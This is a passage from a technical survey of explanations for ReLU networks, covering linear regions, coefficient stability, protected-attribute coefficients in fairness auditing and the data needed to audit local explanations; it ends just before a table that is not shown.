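Sudjianto and colleagues also applied a region's formula to all the training examples to test how well it predicts outcomes outside that region. For house prices, the formula from the largest region had a mean squared error of 0.0025 on its own 20 homes and 0.036 on the whole dataset. For the rings, the AUC of the largest region's formula fell from 0.74 inside the region to 0.50 overall, which is no better than guessing.

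In the FICO data, by contrast, the formulas for six of the ten largest regions did poorly inside their own region but well on the whole dataset. Sudjianto and colleagues call this "extraordinary extrapolation strength" and note that these formulas have similar coefficients. Part of the effect probably comes from using the AUC, because people in the same region tend to resemble one another and are harder to rank than a random mix of applicants. The AUC also stays the same if every coefficient doubles, so two formulas can rank applicants equally well but give different weights to an extra $1,000 of debt.

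### The theoretical maximum and the usual number

A network with *N* hidden units has at most 2^*N* activation patterns, which for the FICO network is 2¹⁶⁰. Along a straight line through the inputs, the limit is much lower. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove that a ReLU network with layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units has at most

$$(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)\cdots(n_L + 1)$$

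linear pieces on any line segment. Wherever the earlier layers are linear, a unit's weighted sum can cross zero only once, so a layer of *n* units cuts each piece into at most *n* + 1. For four layers of 40 units, the limit is 41⁴, or about 2.8 million. The simulated wave has only one input, so its entire input space is a line, yet the training data fell into just 64 regions.

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, explain why real networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum possible. Some choices of weights make a network compute a sawtooth function with exponentially many teeth, but adding a little random noise to the weights destroys most of the teeth. They prove that, for networks with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line is roughly proportional to the number of hidden units, and the average distance from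 an input to the nearest region border is at least a constant divided by the number of hidden units.

In the MNIST experiments, training did not change the distance to the nearest border much. It stayed between about 0.4/*N* and 1.5/*N* throughout, where *N* is the number of units. Depth therefore doesn't create nearly as many regions as the maximum suggests, but doubling the number of units still roughly halves the distance.

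Within that range, the distance first grew and then shrank during training, a pattern that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports. Regions near the data can become larger again if training continues long after the network fits its examples. In experiments by Humayun and colleagues, the number of regions near the data fell sharply at this stage, and the networks also became harder to fool with small changes to the input. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024), which measures the density of region borders around the data, builds on these experiments. Such networks tend to be nearly piecewise constant, so the coefficients near an example may be close to zero. An explanation with such coefficients covers many inputs, but it doesn't help much if it shows only that small changes to the input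 don't matter.

Having few regions can also be a sign that a network has failed to learn its task. Qi and colleagues counted every region of small trained networks within a bounded set of inputs. When they made the task harder by using random labels and adding more examples, the trained networks had markedly fewer regions. In the hardest cases, the networks often failed to form a useful decision boundary.

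### A region with one person in it can still be wide

The number of people in a region is a poor measure of its size when there are many features. Suppose a network has 35 features, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, with one border at the midpoint of each. There would be 2³⁵ regions, or about 34 billion, so almost every one of 7,900 applicants would be alone in their region, even though each region would cover half the range of every feature.

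The distance to the nearest border would be misleading too. Averaged over applicants, the nearest of the 35 borders would be only about 0.014 away, but the border for any particular feature would be 0.25 away. An applicant who changed only their debt could usually change it by much more than 0.014 before crossing a border.

Even when a region contains only one applicant, the formula's coefficients come from weights that the network learned from all the training data, so the formula isn't statistically unreliable in the way that a regression fitted to one person would be. The coefficients describe exactly what the network does in that region, although the network may be wrong about the applicant. The FICO counts therefore don't establish how large a region each formula covers.

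### Do neighbouring regions have similar coefficients?

Defenders of exact formulas can reply that small regions don't matter if the coefficients barely change at the borders. The algebra shows when this is true. Crossing a border normally switches one hidden unit on or off. If $z_k$ is that unit's weighted sum and $c_k$ is the amount that each unit of its output adds to the network's output, then switching it on changes the coefficients by

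$$w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} = c_k \nabla z_k$$

In the two-unit network used earlier, crossing the line $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ switches on a unit with $c_k = -3$ and $\nabla z_k = (1, 1)$. This adds −3 to each coefficient, a large change that takes them from (2, −2) to (−1, −5). In a network with hundreds of units that each contribute little, crossing one border would change the coefficients only slightly, but crossing 50 borders might still change them a lot.

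One could check this directly for each person. Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that the average region has at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, whatever the network's size. For the 35 inputs in the FICO data, that is at most 70 neighbours on average, although regions that contain data tend to have more than others.

The best evidence for the defenders comes from *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022), in which Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues shifted photographs by a few pixels, joined the shifted copies by straight lines in the input space, and tracked the network's output along each line. They counted the regions each line crossed and measured the *absolute deviation*, the area between the actual output and a straight line joining its values at the two ends.

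The number of regions and the deviation from linearity were only weakly related, with rank correlations between −0.15 and 0.27. As Gamba and colleagues made one type of network wider, the number of regions kept rising, but the deviation rose only until the network was just large enough to fit all its training labels, and then fell. Very wide networks can therefore have more regions than narrower ones and still behave more linearly.

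But this measure concerns the output, which can stay close to a straight line while its slope changes sharply, as in the functions with tiny wiggles that Günther and colleagues describe. Low deviation therefore supports neighbourhood methods more than it supports exact formulas, unless the coefficients are also stable. The sharp changes in slope that led Smilkov and colleagues to propose SmoothGrad suggest that the coefficients are often unstable in image classifiers.

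### What merging does to accuracy

Sudjianto and colleagues' answer to small regions is to merge them and refit, as they did with the mortgage network. Any group with too few examples (fewer than 30, say) joins a larger one. The table gives average results on test data over 100 runs:

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | After merging | Linear models left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wave | Squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
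| Simulated rings | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | Squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
| FICO home equity credit | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging raises the error only slightly for house prices and not at all for FICO, but by almost half for the wave. It works best where a simple model would have been enough. However, as in the mortgage example, the merged models no longer reproduce the network.

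Sattelberg and colleagues tried a kind of merging that keeps closer to the network. They computed the local formula for each MNIST image, sorted the formulas for each of the ten outputs into clusters, and replaced each test image's formulas with the averages of their clusters. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly:

| Network | Original | 1 cluster per output | 10 clusters | 10,000 clusters |
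|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 96.0 | 86.8 | 92.3 | 95.5 |
| Small convolutional network | 98.1 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 97.0 |
| Inception | 99.1 | 9.7 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| ResNet | 98.9 | 14.3 | 81.7 | 93.8 |

The single-layer network is nearly linear, since one formula per output keeps most of its accuracy. Inception's rise in accuracy from 9.7% to 96.6% is weaker evidence that its formulas fall into a few types than it appears, because the method chooses a test image's clusters from the formulas the network gave to that image. If the clusters roughly match the ten digits, choosing a cluster already gives away much of the answer. ResNet is a harder case for the defenders, because even with 10,000 clusters per output, or about six training images in each on average, it misclassified more than five times as many images as before.

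### Training for larger regions

A developer can also train the network to have larger regions in the first place. As before, an input's distance to the nearest border is the smallest value of $|z_k| / \lVert \nabla z_k \rVert$ among the hidden units. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, therefore add a penalty to the usual training loss for each unit:

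$$\lVert \nabla z_k \rVert^2 + C \max(0,\; 1 - |z_k|)$$

The penalty is high if the unit's weighted sum is steep or close to zero. They tested it on MNIST, using networks with four layers. The margin in the table is the total change, summed over all pixels, that is certain to leave the median test image in its region:

| Training | Accuracy | Regions for 10,000 test images | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
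| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.005 |
| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.053 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.159 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, the ordinary network's margin allows one pixel to change by about one shade of grey out of 255. The penalty raises this to about 13 shades without reducing accuracy, and to about 40 with a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. These are large improvements, but most images are still the only one in their region. In the network with the largest regions, some regions contained images of both ones and sevens.

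The method had a much smaller effect on a larger network, an 18-layer ResNet tested on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs. It wasn't feasible to compute the margins for this network, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between an image and slightly altered copies. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) pushes borders away from the data for a different purpose, to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter its classification. Either technique could suit a lender that wants stable coefficients in a new model, but an auditor must work with the network the lender already uses.

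### Measuring how far the coefficients change

For a given model, the useful measurement is how much the coefficients change over the range of inputs that the user cares about. Suppose we raise feature *j* by an amount *t* and leave the others alone. If $w_j$ is the feature's coefficient at each point along the way and $e_j$ is a step of one unit in that feature, the output changes by

$$f(x + t e_j) - f(x) = \int_0^t w_j(x + s e_j)\, ds$$

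The coefficient at the starting point predicts the change in the network's output well if it is close to the average coefficient along the path, however many region borders the path crosses.

For the loan applicant from the first section, doubling the debt to $40,000 lowers the score by 25 points instead of the predicted 20, because the coefficient on debt averages −12.5 over that range instead of −10. The coefficient on income stays at 10 for any income above $30,000, so the same formula predicts the effect of a raise exactly. An overall count of regions would not show this difference.

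To cover changes in several features at once, an auditor could draw a few hundred realistic variations of each applicant and compute the coefficients for each one. The auditor could then measure how often each coefficient keeps its sign and how far the coefficient vector moves relative to its original length. Lee and colleagues' test on photographs is similar, but it reports the change in absolute terms, so readers can't tell whether the remaining change is large compared with the gradient. If the auditor has the network's weights, each variation requires one gradient calculation, which takes little compute even for a large network.

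On the FICO data, some of the largest regions have similar coefficients, which suggests that many formulas would do well on this test. But those regions contain few of the applicants. Thousands of others each have a formula that applies to no other applicant, and their results might be quite different.

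## Whether a coefficient on a protected attribute measures dependence on it

A coefficient on sex or race may not measure the dependence an auditor cares about, even if it stays accurate over a wide range. "The prediction depends on sex" can mean that the prediction would change if someone altered only that entry in the person's record, that it would change if the person had always belonged to the other group, or that the two groups get different predictions on average. Three small models show how a coefficient can mislead about each of these. In all three, *a* is the protected attribute, equal to 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

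### A change of attribute that crosses a border

Take a network with a single ReLU and one other feature, *x*:

$$f = \max(0,\; x + a - 1)$$

For a person with *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0, the unit receives −0.7 and is off, so the coefficient on *a* is 0. But if we set *a* to 1, the unit receives 0.3 and the output rises by 0.3. At *a* = 1, the coefficient is 1, which predicts that the output will fall by 1 when *a* changes to 0, although it actually falls by 0.3.

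Both errors arise because the border between the two linear regions lies at *a* = 0.7, a value that no person has. The opposite error is also possible, since the function *a* − 2max(0, *a* − 0.5) has a slope of 1 at *a* = 0 but outputs 0 for both groups. Training examples contain only the values 0 and 1, so they do little to constrain the slope at either value or in between.

If *a* has no influence on *x*, this model violates both counterfactual fairness and the strict form of individual fairness, and a flip test detects the violation. Averaging the slope over the path from *a* = 0 to *a* = 1 also gives exactly 0.3, but takes more work.

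### Can prediction sensitivity miss a violation?

At *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0, both of the audited model's slopes are zero, so prediction sensitivity is zero even with a perfect protected status model. If the lender approves outputs above 0.2, flipping *a* changes the decision. This is a false negative, although Maughan and colleagues write that prediction sensitivity "will not produce false negatives" if the protected status model correctly captures the correlations with protected status.

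They also assume smooth gradients, but smoothness in the ordinary sense isn't enough. Suppose we replace the ReLU with a smooth curve that closely follows it:

$$f = 0.1\,\ln\!\left(1 + e^{10(x + a - 1)}\right)$$

This function has no kinks anywhere. For the same person its slope along *a* is about 0.0009, and changing *a* to 1 still raises the output by about 0.3. The condition that would work is a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the slope along *a* changes by at most *K* per unit of *a*, then

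$$\left|\,f(1) - f(0) - f'(0)\,\right| \leq \frac{K}{2}$$

where the other features stay fixed. A zero slope therefore guarantees a difference of at most *K*/2. For the smooth curve *K* is 2.5, so the guarantee allows a difference of up to 1.25 and is useless here.

Ngong and colleagues take the largest slope among noisy copies. This method would almost certainly detect the problem if the noise on each feature had a standard deviation of 0.5, but would miss it at 0.1.

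The missed cases can also all belong to one group. If *x* ranges from 0 to 1, the slope is zero for everyone with *a* = 0 and one for everyone with *a* = 1. When a high output is favourable, a monitor that flags steep slopes would flag only members of the favoured group and miss everyone who would have scored higher in the other group.

### A proxy with no coefficient to inspect

In the second model, the network never receives *a*, only a feature *z* that equals *a* plus random noise, and it outputs *z* unchanged. The coefficient on *a* is zero for everyone, and there is no input for a flip test to change. But the average output is 1 higher in one group than in the other. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the lender approves outputs above 0.5, it approves 84% of one group and 16% of the other.

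The model violates statistical parity, which a comparison of approval rates reveals. If *a* causes *z*, the model also violates counterfactual fairness. Prediction sensitivity can detect the proxy too, but its signal is weakest for the people whose proxy value identifies their group most clearly. With groups of equal size, the best possible status model has a slope of 1 at *z* = 0.5 but only about 0.07 at *z* = 1.5, where group membership is already almost certain.

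*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a name on a résumé can reveal gender, and so can a combination of features such as browsing history. An auditor who looks for one suspicious coefficient might miss such a combination. For individual decisions, *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) formally defines when one feature's value acts as a proxy for a protected value in a given context. In one example, the audit starts from the features that explain a man's good credit score, constructs a female counterpart and checks what score she would get.

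### A coefficient that removes a bias

The third model has a large coefficient on the protected attribute and is fair by two of the three main criteria. Suppose a test measures merit but adds *b* undeserved points for everyone in group 1, and merit itself is independent of group:

$$\text{recorded score} = \text{merit} + b\,a, \qquad f = \text{recorded score} - b\,a = \text{merit}$$

The coefficient on *a* is −*b*, but the output depends only on merit. If the lender dropped *a* and used the recorded score, the coefficient would be zero and group 1 would gain *b* points. Kusner and colleagues give an insurance example with the same structure, in which adding race to the model removes the unfair penalty for red cars.

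Their method for computing a counterfactual has three steps. Let *b* be 10, and take a person in group 1 with a recorded score of 70:

1. *Abduction*: work out the background factors from the data. Here, merit is 70 − 10 = 60.
2. *Action*: set *a* to 0.
3. *Prediction*: recalculate everything that *a* affects. The recorded score becomes 60, and so does the output.

The output was 60 before the change, so the model is counterfactually fair. It also satisfies statistical parity, because merit has the same distribution in both groups. The model nevertheless fails a flip test, which changes *a* to 0 but leaves the recorded score at 70, so the output rises to 70. In effect, the test compares this person with someone in group 0 whose merit is 70.

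Prediction sensitivity raises the same false alarm because it doesn't let effects cancel. fAux lets them cancel, so it gives the right answer if its auxiliary model implies the right change in the features. Here, raising *a* by 1 raises the recorded score by *b*, and the two contributions to the output, *b* and −*b*, cancel. But an auxiliary model that predicts *a* by copying it would imply no change in the recorded score, and fAux would then report a violation of size *b*.

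The table compares the three models. The entries for the first model are for the person with *x* = 0.3 and *a* = 0, under the assumption that *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups.

| Model | Coefficient on *a* | Change in output if only *a* changes from 0 to 1 | Change if everything *a* causes changes too | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a border | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
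| Proxy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correction | −*b* | −*b* | 0 | 0 |

The coefficient necessarily matches the flip test in the two linear models, but it does not match the counterfactual change in any of the models.

Whether a coefficient of −10 is a fair correction depends on how many points the test adds to group 1's scores. If it adds 10, the correction is exact. If it adds 4, the model penalises group 1 by 6 points, and if it adds 15, group 1 keeps an advantage of 5. The weights are identical in all three cases, so an auditor needs outside evidence about the test to tell them apart.

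### Suppressor variables

In the third model, *a* is what statisticians call a *suppressor variable*, a feature that has no association with the outcome itself but improves predictions by helping to remove noise from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model has to adjust blood pressure for age, so it gives age a nonzero weight even though age alone doesn't help predict the disease.

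The weight can be large. In another of their examples, one feature contains the signal plus noise, and a second contains only noise that correlates with the noise in the first. In the best linear model, the size of the second weight relative to the first is

$$\left|\frac{w_2}{w_1}\right| = \frac{|c|\,s_1}{s_2}$$

where *c* is the correlation between the two noises and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9 and twice as much noise in the first feature, the uninformative feature gets 1.8 times the weight of the informative one.

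*cc-Shapley* (2026) connects this to *collider bias*, which can arise when two independent causes affect the same variable. Merit and group membership are independent in the third model, but both affect the recorded score. Among people with the same recorded score, those in group 1 have lower merit. The best model uses group membership because it is informative once the score is known.

Haufe and colleagues report that gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and several other methods all assign importance to suppressors. They conclude that high importance on a protected attribute does not necessarily mean a model "uses" it, because the model may only be removing variation related to that attribute from other features. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) adds that attribution methods cannot distinguish suppressors from confounders. *Feature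 salience* (2026) makes the same point about a watermark in an image. The watermark may have high importance because the model uses it as a shortcut, or only because the model subtracts its effect on other pixels.

The disagreement is partly about the word "uses". Haufe and colleagues want a feature's importance to indicate that it is associated with the outcome the model predicts. A fairness auditor may care only about the model, and the corrected score does use *a* in its calculation. The coefficient of −*b* accurately describes that calculation, but it is a mistake to conclude from it that one group fares worse.

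### Removing suppressors from explanations

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a way to keep suppressors out of local explanations. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with the coefficients *w* from a local linear model such as LIME's. It computes the local model's output $\tilde{y} = w \cdot x$ for real data near the person, then measures how each feature varies with that output:

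$$\text{score}_j = \frac{\text{Cov}(x_j, \tilde{y})}{\text{Var}(\tilde{y})}$$

The full method also weights the data by distance and adds a penalty to keep the attribution scores stable. In the correction example, $\tilde{y}$ is merit, which doesn't vary with *a*, so *a* has an attribution score of 0 and the recorded score has an attribution score of 1.

For a protected attribute, this turns out to be a familiar quantity. If a share *p* of the nearby people have *a* = 1, and the local model's average outputs for the two groups are $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_0$, then

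$$\text{Cov}(a, \tilde{y}) = p(1-p)\,(\bar{y}_1 - \bar{y}_0)$$

The score is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average output nearby, which is a local version of statistical parity. Like statistical parity, it can miss a penalty that offsets a real difference between the groups. If group 1 had 10 points more merit and a lender deducted 10 points for belonging to it, the averages would be equal and the score would be zero. PatternLocal also fails on the border example when it starts from the gradient, because all the coefficients are zero there.

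Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images where they knew which pixels carried information about the class. One benchmark hides simple block shapes in noise. When the noise is smooth, a model can use background pixels to estimate the noise on top of a shape, which makes those pixels suppressors. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most of the nonlinear tasks, but simple edge detectors did as well or better when the shapes could move and rotate in smooth noise. In another test, PatternLocal's advantage over LIME grew with the share of smooth noise, which is good evidence that it works for the intended reason.

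The second benchmark consists of brain scans with artificial lesions. In the table, "distance" measures how far the importance would have to move to match the true lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance. "Outside" is the share of importance outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. "Top parts" keeps only the parts of the image with importance above 0.9.

| Method | Distance, whole image | Distance, top parts | Outside, whole image | Outside, top parts |
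|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 93% | 80% |
| Laplace edge detector | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

These numbers don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. Over the whole image, it does worse than both integrated gradients and an edge detector that ignores the network. Its distance is the smallest only for the top parts, where integrated gradients still place less importance outside the lesions, though the amount varies enormously between images. PatternLocal does better against LIME, whose coefficients it starts from here and improves a lot in the top parts. None of the tests involves a protected attribute.

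### How explanations change when a model becomes fairer

If attributions measured unfairness well, making a model fairer should change them in a predictable way. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, compared SHAP rankings before and after they enforced *equalised odds*, the requirement that true positive rates and false positive rates be the same in every group. They trained four kinds of model to predict urinary infections in small children, reoffending in the COMPAS data, and serious bleeding in patients on blood thinners. The table shows the rank correlation between each feature's average importance before and after, where 1 means that the order did not change:

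| Model | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

On COMPAS, the gap in error rates between Black defendants and others fell from between 0.31 and 0.40 to at most 0.07. For logistic regression, the gap shrank by about four fifths or more while the ranking hardly changed, so an auditor who compared only the two rankings could easily have missed the improvement. For the neural network on the bleeding data, the ranking for non-Black patients changed considerably, with a correlation of 0.76, although none of the bleeding models had a gap above 0.08 to begin with.

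Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that enforcing fairness can significantly alter the rankings, but their statistical test doesn't show this. It tests whether the two rankings are unrelated, and they treat a failure to rule that out as evidence of a significant difference. With seven features, even a correlation of 0.89 isn't significant at their stricter threshold. Some of the change also arose because the neural network for infections almost stopped predicting them, detecting 52% before the correction and only 1% after. Black and colleagues found that retraining alone can also change explanations, and Anderson and Visweswaran don't control for that.

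### How people judge fairness from attributions

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can spot unfairness in coefficients. A model advised 350 participants as they predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers assigned each applicant a made-up gender in a way that made women more likely to be late. One version of the model used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. In the first round, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of five men and two of five women.

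Some participants also saw a bar chart of each feature's contribution. The model was a logistic regression, so these contributions were computed exactly from its weights. The charts helped people notice the unfairness when gender was one of the bars, but not when university was. One participant who saw a negative bar for a women's college wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

The charts also made people's decisions less fair. In both versions, participants who saw charts accepted fewer women than those who didn't, so even people who could see the bias in the chart were more inclined to follow it. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's predictions.

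Before a second round, some participants learned that the model favoured men and which colleges were associated with women. More of them then recognised the bias through university. Those who also had charts accepted more women than before, while those without charts did not make noticeably fairer decisions. But participants with both the charts and the extra information did no better on fairness than those with neither. People evidently need to know how a feature relates to gender before they can learn anything about gender from its coefficient, and a protected status model could provide that information.

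The experiment doesn't include a correction like the third model. Participants who consider any weight on gender unfair would presumably object to such a correction and prefer the version that ignores gender, even though it favours one group. The participants were online workers, not loan officers, so professionals might respond differently.

Leaving attributions out can be worse. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. The 83 participants saw accurate information about the model but were not told which features it used. Those shown the most information, including charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates,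 agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two conditions. Of the 28 people shown the least information, 12 mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other conditions. No participant correctly identified the two features the model used.

A feature attribution could have revealed this model's dependence on race, but a gradient would not have, because the model is a simple if-then rule whose slope along race is zero for everyone. Changing the recorded race of a single Black man would have revealed the dependence.

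### Why direct use may matter in itself

Defenders of coefficients can reply that using a protected attribute directly is wrong whatever its effect on group averages. Anderson and Visweswaran describe a similar legal distinction between *disparate treatment*, explicitly treating people differently because of their group, and *disparate impact*, harming a group through a rule that looks neutral. Goyal and colleagues note that US law bars lenders from considering gender in loan decisions, which is why their dataset didn't include it. The corrected score in the third model might therefore be illegal for a lender to use even though it is counterfactually fair.

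There is also a moral argument based on *procedural fairness*, which requires that the criteria for judging people not vary systematically between protected groups, even if the outcomes are equal. Popoola and Sheppard trace the idea to work by Thibaut and Walker in social psychology and by Rawls in political philosophy. Ngong and colleagues imagine an applicant who challenges a school's automated rejection and wants to know whether the decision depended on membership of a group, a question that equal admission rates would not answer.

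The original infection calculator included the child's race because infection rates differed between groups in the data. According to Anderson and Visweswaran, later analysis found that including race encoded racial bias and perpetuated existing disparities in treatment. The problem was the model's direct use of race, which anyone could have seen from its coefficients.

This is a good reason to look at coefficients, but in the third model a strict ban on direct use would leave the lender with a recorded score that gives group 1 an undeserved advantage, unless someone could correct the test itself. Measuring the model cannot settle whether that is better than an explicit adjustment, because the question is legal and moral.

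A coefficient is conclusive evidence of direct use only in a linear model. In a ReLU network, an auditor with access to the weights can do better by checking the first layer. If every first-layer weight on *a* is zero, the network cannot use *a* directly for anyone. If some are not zero, a flip test shows whether the attribute affects a particular person's prediction. The coefficient is more useful for an attribute with many values, such as age, as Edström and colleagues argue. A one-year increase in age is also a small change that people actually experience.

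## Whether an outsider can check a local explanation

Most people who receive an explanation cannot see the model's weights or run it on inputs of their choice. A rejected applicant sees one decision and one stated reason. A regulator or a group of applicants can pool many of these and look for reasons that don't fit the decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how much data this takes, and found that it can be more than anyone could collect when each explanation covers only a small group of similar people.

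### What counts as an accurate explanation

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat a local explanation as a region $R_x$ around the person *x*, paired with a simple classifier $g_x$ that should imitate the real model *f* there. *Anchors* fits this description well. It gives a range for some of the features and predicts that nearly everyone within those ranges gets the same decision as the person. Gradients and LIME fit it less well. They amount to a linear rule for a small ball around the person, but if a company supplies only the coefficients, an auditor would have to ask how big the ball is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg exclude Shapley values because it is unclear which region these values cover or which classifier they describe.

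The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the simple classifier gets the decision wrong:

$$L(x) = \Pr\big[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \;\big|\; x' \in R_x\,\big]$$

Suppose the lender approves scores above 50, and approves the loan applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000. The lender might explain this approval with the rule "income must exceed debt by more than $20,000", and state that the rule covers everyone outside the district whose debt is at most $40,000. The rule is exact for debts up to $30,000. But someone with an income of $62,000 and a debt of $40,000 satisfies the rule and is rejected with a score of 47. If the rule wrongly predicts approval for 3% of the people in the region, the local loss is 0.03.

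To judge all of a company's explanations together, the auditor picks a threshold γ and estimates the *explainability loss*, the share of people whose local loss reaches it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr\big[\,L(x) \geq \gamma\,\big]$$

With γ = 0.1, an explainability loss of 0.2 means that one person in five has an explanation that is wrong about at least a tenth of the people it covers. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prefer this measure to the average local loss, which can't distinguish a few terrible explanations from many mediocre ones.

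A low local loss is necessary for trusting an explanation, but it is not sufficient. If a lender approves everyone in a region, any rule that approves them all has a local loss of zero, whichever features it mentions, so an outsider who sees only the decisions cannot tell these rules apart.

### Why small regions are a problem

The auditor in this framework receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and can't choose whom to ask about. The auditor can therefore test one person's explanation only if the sample includes other people from the same region. If the region holds one person in a million, a sample of 10,000 will include nobody else from it about 99 times out of 100.

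The share of the population inside a person's region is its *local mass*, and the smallest local mass over all people is the *locality*, λ. (Confusingly, a lower locality means a more local explanation.) The auditor accepts a relative error $\varepsilon_1$ in the threshold and an error $\varepsilon_2$ in the estimated share. Let ε be the larger of the two. For any auditing method, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the sample size *n* is no more than

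$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The exponent is close to 1, so halving the smallest region nearly doubles the data required. With the constants from their proof and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 13,000 people for a locality of one in a million and about 7 million for one in a billion. The result holds for almost any population, even if each explanation is just a box in which the rule gives everyone the same decision.

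They also describe a method that works with enough data. It splits the sample in two and uses the second half to test the explanations given to the first. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

people. The second term is a product of two requirements. It takes about 1/λ people to find one in a given region, and about $1/(\gamma\varepsilon_1)^2$ people in the region to measure its local loss precisely enough. With a locality of one in a million, γ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon_1$ = 0.01, this comes to a trillion. The two bounds agree on how the requirement grows as regions shrink, but they leave an enormous range for the actual number.

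An auditor who only wants to know whether the explanations are broadly reliable needs less data. If each of 10,000 people has a region that holds one person in a million, the sample should contain about 100 cases in which one person falls inside another's region. If the rules were wrong half the time, about 50 of those comparisons would fail, which would be easy to notice. This pooled check estimates roughly the average local loss, so it can't establish how many individual explanations are bad. Still, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's warning that users may be unable to tell whether explanations are completely made up seems too strong for regions of this size.

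The argument is more convincing for the much smaller regions that can arise with many features. In an artificial example, people lie on three concentric spheres, and the model accepts those on the inner and outer spheres and rejects those on the middle one. For a person on the outer sphere, a linear rule inside a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a share $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where *d* is the number of features. With 10 features, that share is about one person in 20,000. With 35, it is one in 17 quadrillion, and even the pooled check would need more than a billion people to produce 100 comparisons.

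Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure the locality of explanations in use, but they argue that it must be tiny for images, since a map of the important pixels in one photograph would hardly help to classify another. They think Anchors can be auditable on tables with few features. For credit data, whether an auditor can check an explanation could depend on the kind of explanation. Most applicants in the FICO data were alone in their linear region, so an auditor given an exact formula for one of them would have no other applicant to test it on, whereas a rule fitted over a wide neighbourhood might cover hundreds of people.

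### How much truthful explanations help

XAudit, by Yadav and colleagues, reaches a more optimistic conclusion because its auditor can trust the explanations. The auditor also knows what type of model the company uses and chooses every profile to submit. The auditor tries to find out whether a feature such as sex can ever change a decision.

If a share ε of all pairs that differ only in that feature get different decisions, finding one by random search, with probability 1 − δ and no explanations, takes about

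$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. For one pair in a thousand and a probability of 95%, that is about 3,000 pairs.

How much an explanation reveals about a model depends on the type of explanation. For a linear model, one *counterfactual*, the nearest profile with the opposite decision, is enough to recover the relative weights. The shortest path to a flat decision boundary is perpendicular to it, so the differences between the original profile and the counterfactual are proportional to the model's weights.

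In the worst case, anchors don't help at all, because the box contains only profiles whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested boxes of a fixed size around each profile, and treated up to 30 points from each box as extra examples with known decisions. On the Adult data, this let the auditor estimate a linear model's weights with lower error and fewer than half as many queries.

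For a decision tree, the explanation is the path of yes-or-no questions that led to the decision. The auditor changes one answer at a time to explore other branches until the feature appears. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs for some of the trees they tested:

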